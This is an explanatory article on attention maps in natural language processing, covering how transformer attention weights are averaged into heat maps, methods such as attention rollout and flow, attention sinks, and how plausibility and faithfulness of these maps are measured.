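# Plausibility and faithfulness of aggregated attention maps in natural language processing

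## What an attention map shows, and two standards for judging it

In natural language processing, an attention map shows how much weight a neural network put on each word of a text while computing its output. It is usually a heat map of the text, with stronger colour behind the words that received more weight. Researchers and developers often present these maps as explanations of the output. If a classifier labels a film review negative and the map highlights "waste" in strong red, most readers will conclude that this word decided the label.

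Current language models compute many tables of attention weights for every text, so an attention map usually shows an aggregate, in which the tables have been averaged or otherwise combined into one score per word. Researchers call a map plausible if people find the highlighted words a convincing reason for the output. Whether those words actually drove the output is a separate question, called faithfulness.

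### From words to weights

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. The initial vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, apart from a code for its position. The model needs information from the surrounding tokens to distinguish the two meanings, and it uses attention to bring that information in.

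The version now in general use comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Their formula is short:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The model multiplies each token's current vector by matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value vector. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row per token. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A high score means that the query and key match closely.

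Here d_k is the number of entries in each key vector, 64 in the original model. Dot products tend to grow as vectors gain entries, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the network with almost no signal to learn from, so they divided the scores by the square root of d_k. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. This produces the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one in each row. Multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each row.

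For example, suppose that in the phrase "not very good", the query of "good" has scaled scores of 2 with "not", 0 with "very" and 1 with itself. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The result for "good" is then a mixture of 67% of the value vector of "not", 9% of that of "very" and 24% of its own. A heat map of this row would colour "not" most strongly. But a reader cannot tell from the 0.67 how large the value vector of "not" is, or what the rest of the network does with the mixture.

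### Where the pictures came from

Attention and the practice of visualizing it both predate the transformer. Around 2014, neural translation systems relied on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running vector. The standard design compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and translation quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed keeping one vector for every source word instead. For each word of the translation, the system computed a set of weights over the source words, again summing to one, and used the weighted sum of the source vectors to choose the next word.

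Bahdanau and colleagues plotted these weights as a greyscale grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. Brighter squares marked higher weights. The bright squares mostly followed the diagonal because the two languages share much of their word order, but they left it where the order differs. For "European Economic Area", the weights ran backwards through the English words as the system produced "zone économique européenne". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the system put weight on both "the" and "man". This makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it. Bahdanau and colleagues took the grid to show which source positions counted as more important for each output word. Three of their four grids showed sentences chosen at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown vocabulary.

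Translation was an easy place to start judging attention maps, because anyone who knows both languages can say which words correspond. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong and colleagues (2015) printed a reference alignment next to their models' attention maps, which were less sharp. One model put stray weight on the word "reality" and on the full stop. Luong and colleagues attributed this to a tendency to refer back to the start of the source sequence, which was the end of the English sentence because they fed it in backwards.

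Within about a year, attention maps had spread to tasks that have no alignment to check them against. Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, used attention in image captioning and listed the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as one advantage. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, built a system that answered fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles, and coloured the words of the article by attention weight to show what they called its inference process. With learned weights, the system answered 63.0% of the CNN test questions correctly, against 39.4% for a version that weighted every word equally. This is good evidence that attention matters to the system as a whole, but much weaker evidence that the coloured words in a particular article produced a particular answer.

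### One weight per word

These early systems shared a layout that made the pictures easy to believe. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out its standard form for classification. A recurrent network turns the T words of a text into T vectors, h₁ to h_T. A single attention layer gives each position one weight, α₁ to α_T. The model adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum to an output layer:

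prediction = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is the set of learned parameters of the output layer, and σ is a function that turns the layer's result into a prediction. All of the output layer's input comes through the weighted sum. Since each word has one weight in that sum, it is natural to read the weight as the word's share in the decision.

Some of the people who drew the first maps saw problems with this reading. Hermann and colleagues pointed out that the vector at each position also carries context from far away in the text, because the recurrent network processes the whole document in both directions. In "not good", the vector at "good" may well contain the negation, so weight on "good" need not mean that the word itself mattered. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) studied whether one sentence follows from another in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, and urged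 caution for a different reason. Their network combined the attention-weighted sum with the last state of the recurrent network, so information could reach the output without passing through attention. They hand-picked their illustrations from ten randomly drawn samples.

Such cautions did little to slow the practice, partly because the weights are easy to obtain and display. The model already computes them, whereas measuring a word's influence by deleting it means running the model again for every word. The weights are never negative, so a single colour scale is enough, and they sum to one, so they look like percentages of a decision. In their survey *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) add that the weights sit between the input and the rest of the network, and that training shapes them for the task.

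In 2019, Jain and Wallace listed half a dozen papers that claimed interpretability based on attention, and noted that one of them had made the same claim himself. They disputed the inference that a word with high attention is largely responsible for a model's prediction. In their example, the attention map highlights "waste" in a review, and they call it tempting to hold that word largely responsible for the negative prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed their grounds for rejecting the inference.

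### Many tables per sentence

The transformer kept the attention weights but dropped the recurrent network. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, known as heads, and each head has its own learned matrices and therefore its own table of attention weights. The original model had eight heads per attention layer, with six layers in the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) and six in the decoder (the half that writes the translation). For a sentence of 20 tokens, the encoder alone produces 48 tables of 400 weights each, or 19,200 weights, compared with 20 for the older classifier.

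These numbers also do not affect the output directly. A bypass called a residual connection runs around every attention operation and adds the token's old vector to the new mixture. Between one attention operation and the next, another network transforms each vector separately. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "waste" already contains information from the whole sentence, so a weight on that position is only loosely a weight on the word "waste". Both cautions from 2015 apply more strongly here, because the mixing and bypassing now happen in every layer.

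Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, as a "side benefit". One of their figures shows the attention from only one word, "making", in one layer, with a different colour for each head. Many of the heads link "making" to "more difficult", which comes later in the sentence. Vaswani and colleagues presented the heads as doing different jobs and did not merge them into one map.

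A separate precursor of the merged map had appeared a few months earlier in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017). Lin, Feng and colleagues placed several sets of attention weights over one recurrent network, each meant to pick out a different aspect of the sentence, and drew a heat map for each set. They also added all the sets together, rescaled the total to sum to one, and coloured restaurant reviews with the result to give a general view of what the model focused on. Much the same method works on a transformer, and the output looks just like the older maps, with a single text and one colour per word. A reader cannot tell from the display whether it was made from 20 numbers or 19,200. Research on attention as explanation was slow to address models with many heads, and Bibal and colleagues still counted only a few such studies.

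### Plausibility and faithfulness

The terms for judging such a map come mostly from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They complained that many authors conflated the two or never said which one they meant to achieve. The terms were not yet standard, and other writers had used "persuasiveness" for plausibility and "fidelity" for something close to faithfulness.

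An invented example shows the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Suppose a classifier labels this review negative: "A dull film with no ideas. Posted via mobile." Suppose also that most reviews posted from phones in its training data were negative, so the classifier may have based its label on the last three words instead of the criticism.

| The map highlights | The classifier relied on | Plausible? | Faithful? |
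|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | "dull" | Yes | Yes |
| "dull" | "via mobile" | Yes | No |
| "via mobile" | "via mobile" | No | Yes |
| the full stops | "dull" | No | No |

The reader sees exactly the same picture in the top two rows and cannot tell from it whether the classifier is sound or has learned a quirk of its training data. The map that would expose the quirk looks broken. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore held that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only report whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case when, for instance, a judge takes it for the actual basis of a prediction about reoffending.

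An attention map can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, although the maps would have no connection to how the model worked.

Plausibility and faithfulness both come in degrees, which the table does not show. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strictly faithful one would probably never be found. They called for ways to measure whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input. Heat maps depend on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi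 and Goldberg stated this assumption without endorsing it. Even the phrase "not good" conflicts with independence, since the effect of "good" depends on the word before it. Perfect faithfulness would not be much use by itself. As Bibal and colleagues observe, if nobody had to understand the explanation, the most faithful one would be the model itself.

People therefore have a legitimate reason to tidy a map for display, and some do. In *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* (2021), a project on summarizing health records, the raw attention scores had an irregular pattern and differed little from sentence to sentence. The developers applied a quantile transformation, which replaces each score according to its rank so that the scores follow a bell curve. The top sentences then stood out in a much rosier colour, and the developers expected the display to save clinicians reading time.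 The transformation changed the spacing between the scores but not the ranking of the sentences or the model. Because it works from ranks, a record whose sentences received almost equal attention can look as vivid as one in which a sentence received far more attention than the rest.

The new map is certainly easier to read, but it is much less clear whether it explains the model better. The same doubt applies to every other way of cleaning up an attention map.

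## How many attention tables become one heat map, and what is lost

A program builds an attention map from the tables inside the model before anyone tidies it for display. The base version of BERT, a transformer that researchers often use for text classification, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 128 tokens, it computes 144 tables, which hold about 2.4 million attention weights in total. The heat map of that text has at most 128 scores.

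Developers have no standard way to reduce many attention tables to one heat map. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, collected the operations in common use and added a few of their own. They averaged the heads, multiplied them or picked one, did the same with the layers, and then calculated scores from the resulting table in one of four ways. For a single run on a single text, a model with H heads per layer and M layers yields (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible maps, which is 784 for BERT.

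### From tables to colours

Developers first choose which layers to use. Some average all of them, and others pick one, such as the last. The choice matters because attention patterns change with depth. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Heads in the early layers often attended to the classification token, a marker that BERT needs at the start of every text and whose final vector goes to the classifier. Heads in the middle layers often attended to the separator token, which marks the end of a text, and heads in the deep layers to full stops and commas. These tokens often received more than half of a head's attention. Switching from a middle layer to a deep one may therefore only move the heat map's strongest colour from the separator token to a punctuation mark.

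Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how well attention in different layers of a small model tracks each token's influence on the output. They trained a six-layer transformer to read the start of a sentence and decide whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Then they ablated each token in turn, replacing it with a placeholder, and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. If attention tracks influence, the tokens with the most attention should cause the largest changes. The average rank correlation between attention and these changes, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.69 for the first layer, −0.11 for the third and 0.29 for the last. The values varied widely from sentence to sentence.

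Within each layer, the developer must combine the heads, usually by averaging them. For example, two heads might distribute the classification token's attention over the five tokens of the invented review "the sequel was slow." as follows. For simplicity, the classification token's weight on itself is zero.

| | the | sequel | was | slow | . | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | sequel |
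| Head B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | full stop |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | full stop |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.50 | full stop |
| Product | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.050 | slow |

The full stop ranks first in the mean, although it ranks joint last in head A. The order of the top three tokens in the mean (full stop, "sequel", "slow") does not match the order in either head. Multiplying the heads puts "slow" first, because it is the only token that gets more than the minimum weight in both. If the classifier labelled this review negative, most people would prefer the multiplied map. That makes the map more plausible, but these numbers do not show that the classifier relied on "slow".

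Summing the heads ranks tokens in the same order as averaging them. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, used the maximum across heads, hoping to keep strong signals from specialized heads and filter out weak ones. But as the table shows, one extreme weight in one head is then enough to decide the top token, whatever that head does in the model.

The combined table has a row and a column for every token. Each row contains one token's attention to all tokens, and each column contains the attention one token receives. For BERT, developers usually show the row of the classification token. Chat models have no such token. They generate text one token at a time, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Lan and colleagues therefore read the row of the latest token, whereas Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry averaged over all the tokens in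 the model's answer (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025).

Other developers use the columns. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, wanted to find words that an attacker had planted in a text to trigger a wrong output. For the attention part of their score, they averaged all heads in all layers into one table and added up each column:

score of token k = Σⱼ āⱼₖ

Here āⱼₖ is the average attention weight from token j to token k. Each row sums to 1, but a column can sum to anything from 0 to the number of tokens. The top word can depend on whether you read the rows or the columns, as in this invented table for the text "dull film".

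| Attention from | to classification token | to "dull" | to "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| classification token | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "dull" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "film" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Column sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

A map of the first row highlights "dull", and a map of the column sums highlights "film". Column sums also favor early tokens in models that write text from left to right. Suppose every token in a five-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first token then receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, while the last receives 0.20 from itself. The map strongly highlights the start of the text even though the model has no preference for it. Das and colleagues worked with BERT and similar models, in which every token can draw on every other, so their scores do not have this bias.

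The developer must then turn token scores into word scores. Clark and colleagues found that BERT split about 8% of the words in their data into pieces. They added up the attention that a word's pieces received and averaged the attention that the pieces paid, so each word's outgoing weights still sum to 1. Suppose a model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with weights of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and gives "dull" 0.20. Adding the pieces gives "unwatchable" 0.30, which ranks it above "dull", while averaging them gives it 0.10, which ranks it below. Addition favours rare words, which tend to have more pieces. Mylonas and colleagues averaged when they scored whole sentences, so that length alone could not give a sentence the highest score.

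Rescaling comes next, because raw weights in a long text are often too small to produce visible colours. Lan and colleagues expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided the weights of each head by that head's largest weight before drawing them. Rescaling a finished map in these ways does not change how the words rank, but it can hide how much their scores differ. A common method sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, which turns the averaged "sequel" map into 0, 0.8, 0, 0.7 and 1. It produces the same picture from an almost flat map with scores of 0.190, 0.206, 0.190, 0.204 and 0.210.

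Attention weights are never negative, so a reader cannot tell whether a word counted for or against the output. Mylonas and colleagues tried to get negative scores by using the numbers from before the softmax step. When these numbers were averaged in the usual way, the maps came last among ten techniques on every BERT dataset in their faithfulness test. Many of the maps contained only negative scores, so they still did not separate words that counted for an output from those that counted against it.

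Mylonas and colleagues also counted which recipes gave the best map for each text. Averaging the layers was best for 36% of the texts, averaging the heads for 27%, and reading the classification token's row for 43%. Each was the most frequent winner at its step. They judged the maps by their agreement with human rationales, the words that annotators had marked as the reason for a label, so the percentages measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

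Faithfulness was tested by replacing tokens one by one and checking whether the highly ranked ones had the largest effect on BERT's prediction. On a dataset of sentence pairs that agree or contradict each other, the usual way of combining attention tables scored 0.246, and the single method that had worked best on a set of texts scored 0.453. On cancer abstracts, they scored 0.239 and 0.240. Picking a new method for every text raised the scores to 0.636 on the sentence pairs and 0.349 on the abstracts. But this procedure chose and graded each map with the same faithfulness measure, so part of the gain was guaranteed.

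### Attention rollout and attention flow

Vectors in the upper layers already mix information from several words, and a plain average over layers does not account for this. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens.

Their method first averages the heads in each layer, giving one table W per layer. It then allows for the residual connection around each attention operation. If V is the table of vectors entering the layer, the vectors leaving it are roughly V + WV, or (W + I)V. I is the identity matrix, a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, so it stands for every token keeping its own vector. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

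A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Finally, the method multiplies the adjusted tables as matrices, with later layers on the left. For a model with L layers, rollout is A_L × … × A₂ × A₁. The following invented example has two tokens and two layers. Each cell gives the weight on token 1 and then on token 2.

| | Layer 1, raw | Layer 1, adjusted | Layer 2, raw | Layer 2, adjusted | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
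| Row of token 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| Row of token 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.24, 0.76 |

Information from the original token 1 can reach the final vector of token 1 by two paths. It can stay in place through both layers, with a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or it can move to position 2 in the first layer and return in the second, with a weight of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The two weights add up to 0.52. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also expresses rollout as a sum over all paths.

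A map of the raw last layer would colour token 2 four times as strongly as token 1, but the rollout map puts token 1 slightly ahead. Multiplying the two raw tables without the identity matrix would give 0.28 for token 1 and 0.72 for token 2, so the reversal in this example depends on the assumption that half of every vector passes through unchanged. Rollout makes this assumption in every layer of every model, however long the old vector is relative to the mixture that the layer adds to it.

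Attention flow, a second method from Abnar and Zuidema, treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. It calculates the maximum flow between a final vector and each original token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity. For token 1 in the example, the flow is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for the original token 1 and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for token 2. The method computes each flow separately, so the results need not sum to 1. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments because it was much slower.

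Both methods did well on the verb task. At the last layer, the average rank correlation with the effect of replacing tokens was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. They did much worse on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. There, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. On 100 samples, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Such small gains over raw attention suggest that the verb task made the methods look better than they are.

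Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would be biased towards the first tokens in models that write from left to right. For example, suppose a text has two tokens, and the second divides its attention equally between the first and itself in every layer. With the adjustment, the second token keeps 0.75 of its own vector at each layer. After 12 layers, rollout attributes only 0.75¹², or about 3%, to the second token and 97% to the first. The first token's share grows with every layer because the first token cannot attend to later tokens.

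Lan and colleagues tested rollout on such a model, Llama 3.1-8B, with 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying passage. They checked how highly each method ranked the tokens of the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, random scores reached 0.113, rollout 0.147, and their own method 0.601. Their method takes the largest weight over the heads in each layer and multiplies these weights token by token across the layers, with a minimum value so that one weak layer cannot erase a token. A map could mark the answer without describing how the model found it, so they also tested faithfulness by removing tokens in order of their scores and measuring the damage to the output. Rollout again did better than random scores, but its result was about a third of their own method's.

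### Heads that disagree

Averaging gives every head equal influence on the map, regardless of its influence on the model. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, criticized earlier studies for looking only at the mean or maximum over heads, which obscures what individual heads do. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT with specific patterns, including one that connected direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy and another that connected words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. No single head did well on grammar in general. The best one identified the right grammatical partner for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

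Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked a newer model, Phi-3.5-mini, for the length of a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. In one head, the strongest weights fell on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the player's three goals. Two other heads put high weights on parts of the report that seemed unrelated to the question. An average would combine the useful head with many others like these two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted that earlier attention-based attributions had been accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others, and proposed learning a separate coefficient for each head instead.

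In 2019, two groups tested how much each head mattered by removing heads from translation models. Both measured translation quality in BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a trained English-to-French model with 16 heads per layer and replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. Removing a head had a statistically significant effect on quality for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and in half of those cases the translations improved.

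Michel and colleagues then removed many heads together, starting with those that seemed least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply after that. Some layers needed several heads. Cutting the last layer of attention between decoder and encoder to a single head lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points from about 36.

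Voita and colleagues removed a larger share of heads than Michel and colleagues did, using a smaller English-to-Russian model. They attached a gate to each encoder head and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, so the model learned to work with fewer heads. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU points. The heads that remained longest mostly attended to a neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation. Voita and colleagues could probably remove more heads because training let the remaining ones adapt.

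These results are a problem for averaged maps, because a head the model can do without adds as much colour as one it needs. However, removable heads may still contribute to the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, while removing both may have a large one. BLEU scores and accuracies also summarize a whole test set, so they can hide a head that rarely matters but may determine the output for a particular text. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) interprets the 2019 experiments as evidence of redundancy, and cites newer work in which a head's effect depends on the context.

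Some evidence suggests that heads agree more than the "sequel" example implies. *ProxyAttn* (2025) examined long texts and found that, outside the first layer, different heads concentrated on largely the same tokens. Ranking the tokens by their average weight captured most of what the individual heads focused on. The heads differed mainly in how narrowly they concentrated their attention. The paper aimed to speed up models by skipping unimportant parts of a text, and broad overlap is enough for that. A heat map needs closer agreement, because readers look mostly at the few strongest colours, and heads that focus on the same several hundred tokens can still differ in which three they weight most heavily.

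### What the weights leave out

Even a map of a single head would be incomplete, because it shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply, which differ in length. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a token whose value vector has length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the second token contributes five times as much as the first, but the heat map colours it only a quarter as strongly.

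In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a real head of this kind in the language model Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts nearly all its weight on it. Otherwise, it puts its weight on the start token, a marker at the beginning of the text. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start token had the shortest, so equally strong colours for these two tokens in the head's map would stand for very different amounts of information.

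The map also omits the direction of the value vectors. If "slow" and "brilliant" each get a weight of 0.5 and their value vectors are equally long but point in opposite directions, the weighted sum is zero. The map then shows both words as important even though the head has contributed nothing. Mylonas and colleagues mention a related result from earlier research, that different sets of weights can produce the same output when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have entries. Those vectors have 64 entries in the original transformer, so for any text of more than 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, different maps can correspond to the same head output.

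Attention tables also leave out the feed-forward networks, which transform the vectors between attention operations. If a head copies information about "sequel" into the vector of the classification token and the next feed-forward network removes that information, the word still stays coloured on the map. Abnar and Zuidema add that the feed-forward networks combine information from different heads, so they analysed a single head in an upper layer by treating all the heads below it as one. Methods that include value vectors or gradients in the scores can correct some of these omissions, but they need more than the attention weights.

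### Attention sinks

The full stop in the "sequel" example is an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention but contributes little content. Attention sinks are very common in real models. Clark and colleagues reported that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the separator token. If attention had been spread evenly, the two separators in a passage would together have received about 1/64 of it.

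Clark and colleagues cautiously concluded that a BERT head uses the separator token as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing when the head's function does not apply. The head that connects objects to verbs, for example, put its weight on the separator when the current word was not a noun. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to the separator also had very little effect on BERT's output. The separator did not seem to collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If it did, its own attention should have spread over the passage, but more than 90% went to itself and the other separator token.

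A head needs such a way out because softmax forces its weights to sum to 1. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses this constraint in a simplified mathematical model in which only one token in each text is relevant. Heads that do not focus on that token have to put their weight on irrelevant ones, which makes the attention maps noisy. The noise declined with modified versions of softmax that let a head reduce its total weight.

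In models that write from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the limit on which tokens each token can attend to. Every later token can attend to the first, but the first can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes anything new into its vector. This makes it a stable place for surplus attention. The token's meaning seems to be irrelevant, since sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens (*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, 2026). In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token started low and jumped around layer 2, just as that token's vector suddenly became very long.

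The first token's long vector does not lead to a large contribution. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the key and value vectors computed from it are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token attracts attention because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it a high score even though the key is short.

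Sinks grow with the size of the model. Barbero and colleagues found that in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the start token, and about 80% of the heads formed strong sinks. If the start token receives 0.80 in an averaged map, the words of a 100-word text share the remaining 0.20 and get 0.002 each on average. With colours scaled to the highest score, the start token is bright and the text looks blank. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to remove the sink before they show the map.

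The model does need its sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues named them while trying to make models run more efficiently on endless text. When they kept only the most recent tokens in memory, the model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping just the first four tokens as well restored the predictions.

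Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending over many layers. In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the vectors of the other tokens. The change spread much further when they had removed the start token. On this account, a high weight on the sink accurately indicates that a head is adding little information from other tokens, but a heat map makes the sink token look important.

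Researchers have not settled whether sinks are always empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes two studies that disagree about whether the sink is a null position or a place where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work reporting that, in models that process images and text, the sink carries structured information about the whole input and influences the output. If this is also true of other models, deleting the sink from a map would remove part of the explanation as well as noise. The evidence from BERT and Gemma favours the null interpretation, but it comes from text models and, in Gemma's case, from close study of one head.

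The location of the sink can vary too. Diffusion language models refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sink in these models moves between steps and often falls on blank spaces or placeholder tokens. Deleting the first token would not remove such a sink. Some newer designs try to make sinks unnecessary by adding a gate to the output of each head, so a head can contribute nothing without putting its weight on a sink.

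## Measuring plausibility and faithfulness, and whether they go together

Deleting an attention sink or using rollout instead of a plain average changes a heat map. Researchers have to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately to tell whether the new map is better.

### Human highlights as a standard

Most plausibility scores rely on human rationales: a map scores well if it highlights the words that annotators marked.

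Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI in 2018 for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It has about 549,000 labelled sentence pairs. HateXplain has 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes both datasets in a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, along with 2,000 film reviews in which annotators marked whole phrases. For Yelp-HAT, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues asked people to highlight the words that mattered for classifying Yelp reviews (*Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, 2020).

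Annotators' instructions affect which words count as correct. Camburu and colleagues asked theirs to concentrate on the less obvious words behind a label and not on words repeated in both sentences. For the invented pair "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing an instrument", an annotator following this instruction would mark "guitar" and "instrument" but not "man" or "playing". However, a model has good reason to compare the repeated words too, since "A woman is cooking" would not imply the second sentence. A faithful map might therefore colour "man" and "playing", and it would score lower on plausibility because annotators were told not to concentrate on repeated words.

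People also disagree about which words matter. Bibal and colleagues put the agreement among Sen and colleagues' annotators at around 70%. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, had four people mark texts from eight datasets. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.29 on a set of yes/no questions to 0.66 on easy science questions. A map that doesn't match the words one person marked may therefore match another's.

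### Scoring a map against people

Suppose a review with a negative label reads "The acting was superb but the plot made no sense", and annotators mark "plot", "made", "no" and "sense". A map ranks "sense" first, then "superb", "no", "plot", "was", "made" and the rest, and the developer highlights the top three words. Three common scores for this map are as follows.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
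|---|---|---|
| IoU (intersection over union) | 2 shared words out of 5 in either set | 0.40 |
| Token F1 | precision 2/3, recall 2/4 | 0.57 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | average of 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' words that the map highlights. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The area under the precision-recall curve needs no cut-off. To calculate it, researchers usually go down the whole ranking and average the precision at each word the annotators marked. Dhaini and colleagues also use a stricter score, IoU-F1, which counts a match only if the overlap exceeds 50%, so the map in the example would not count as a match.

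IoU and token F1 depend on how many words the developer highlights. If annotators mark 2 words in a 20-word text and the map always shows the top 20% (4 words), its IoU cannot exceed 0.5. Tropeano and colleagues avoided this by highlighting as many words as the annotators had marked. None of these scores involves the model, so a map from a different classifier, or one coloured by hand, would get the same score for the same colours.

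Other researchers ask people to judge finished maps. In a 2019 experiment described by Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues took the three words with the most attention in each of 200 samples and asked judges whether those words were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) above 0.8. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) gave people two maps and asked which one explained the prediction better overall, which contained all the necessary words and which left out the unnecessary ones. Such ratings are easier to collect than rationales, but they may be more lenient, because people can accept a highlighted word that they would not have marked themselves.

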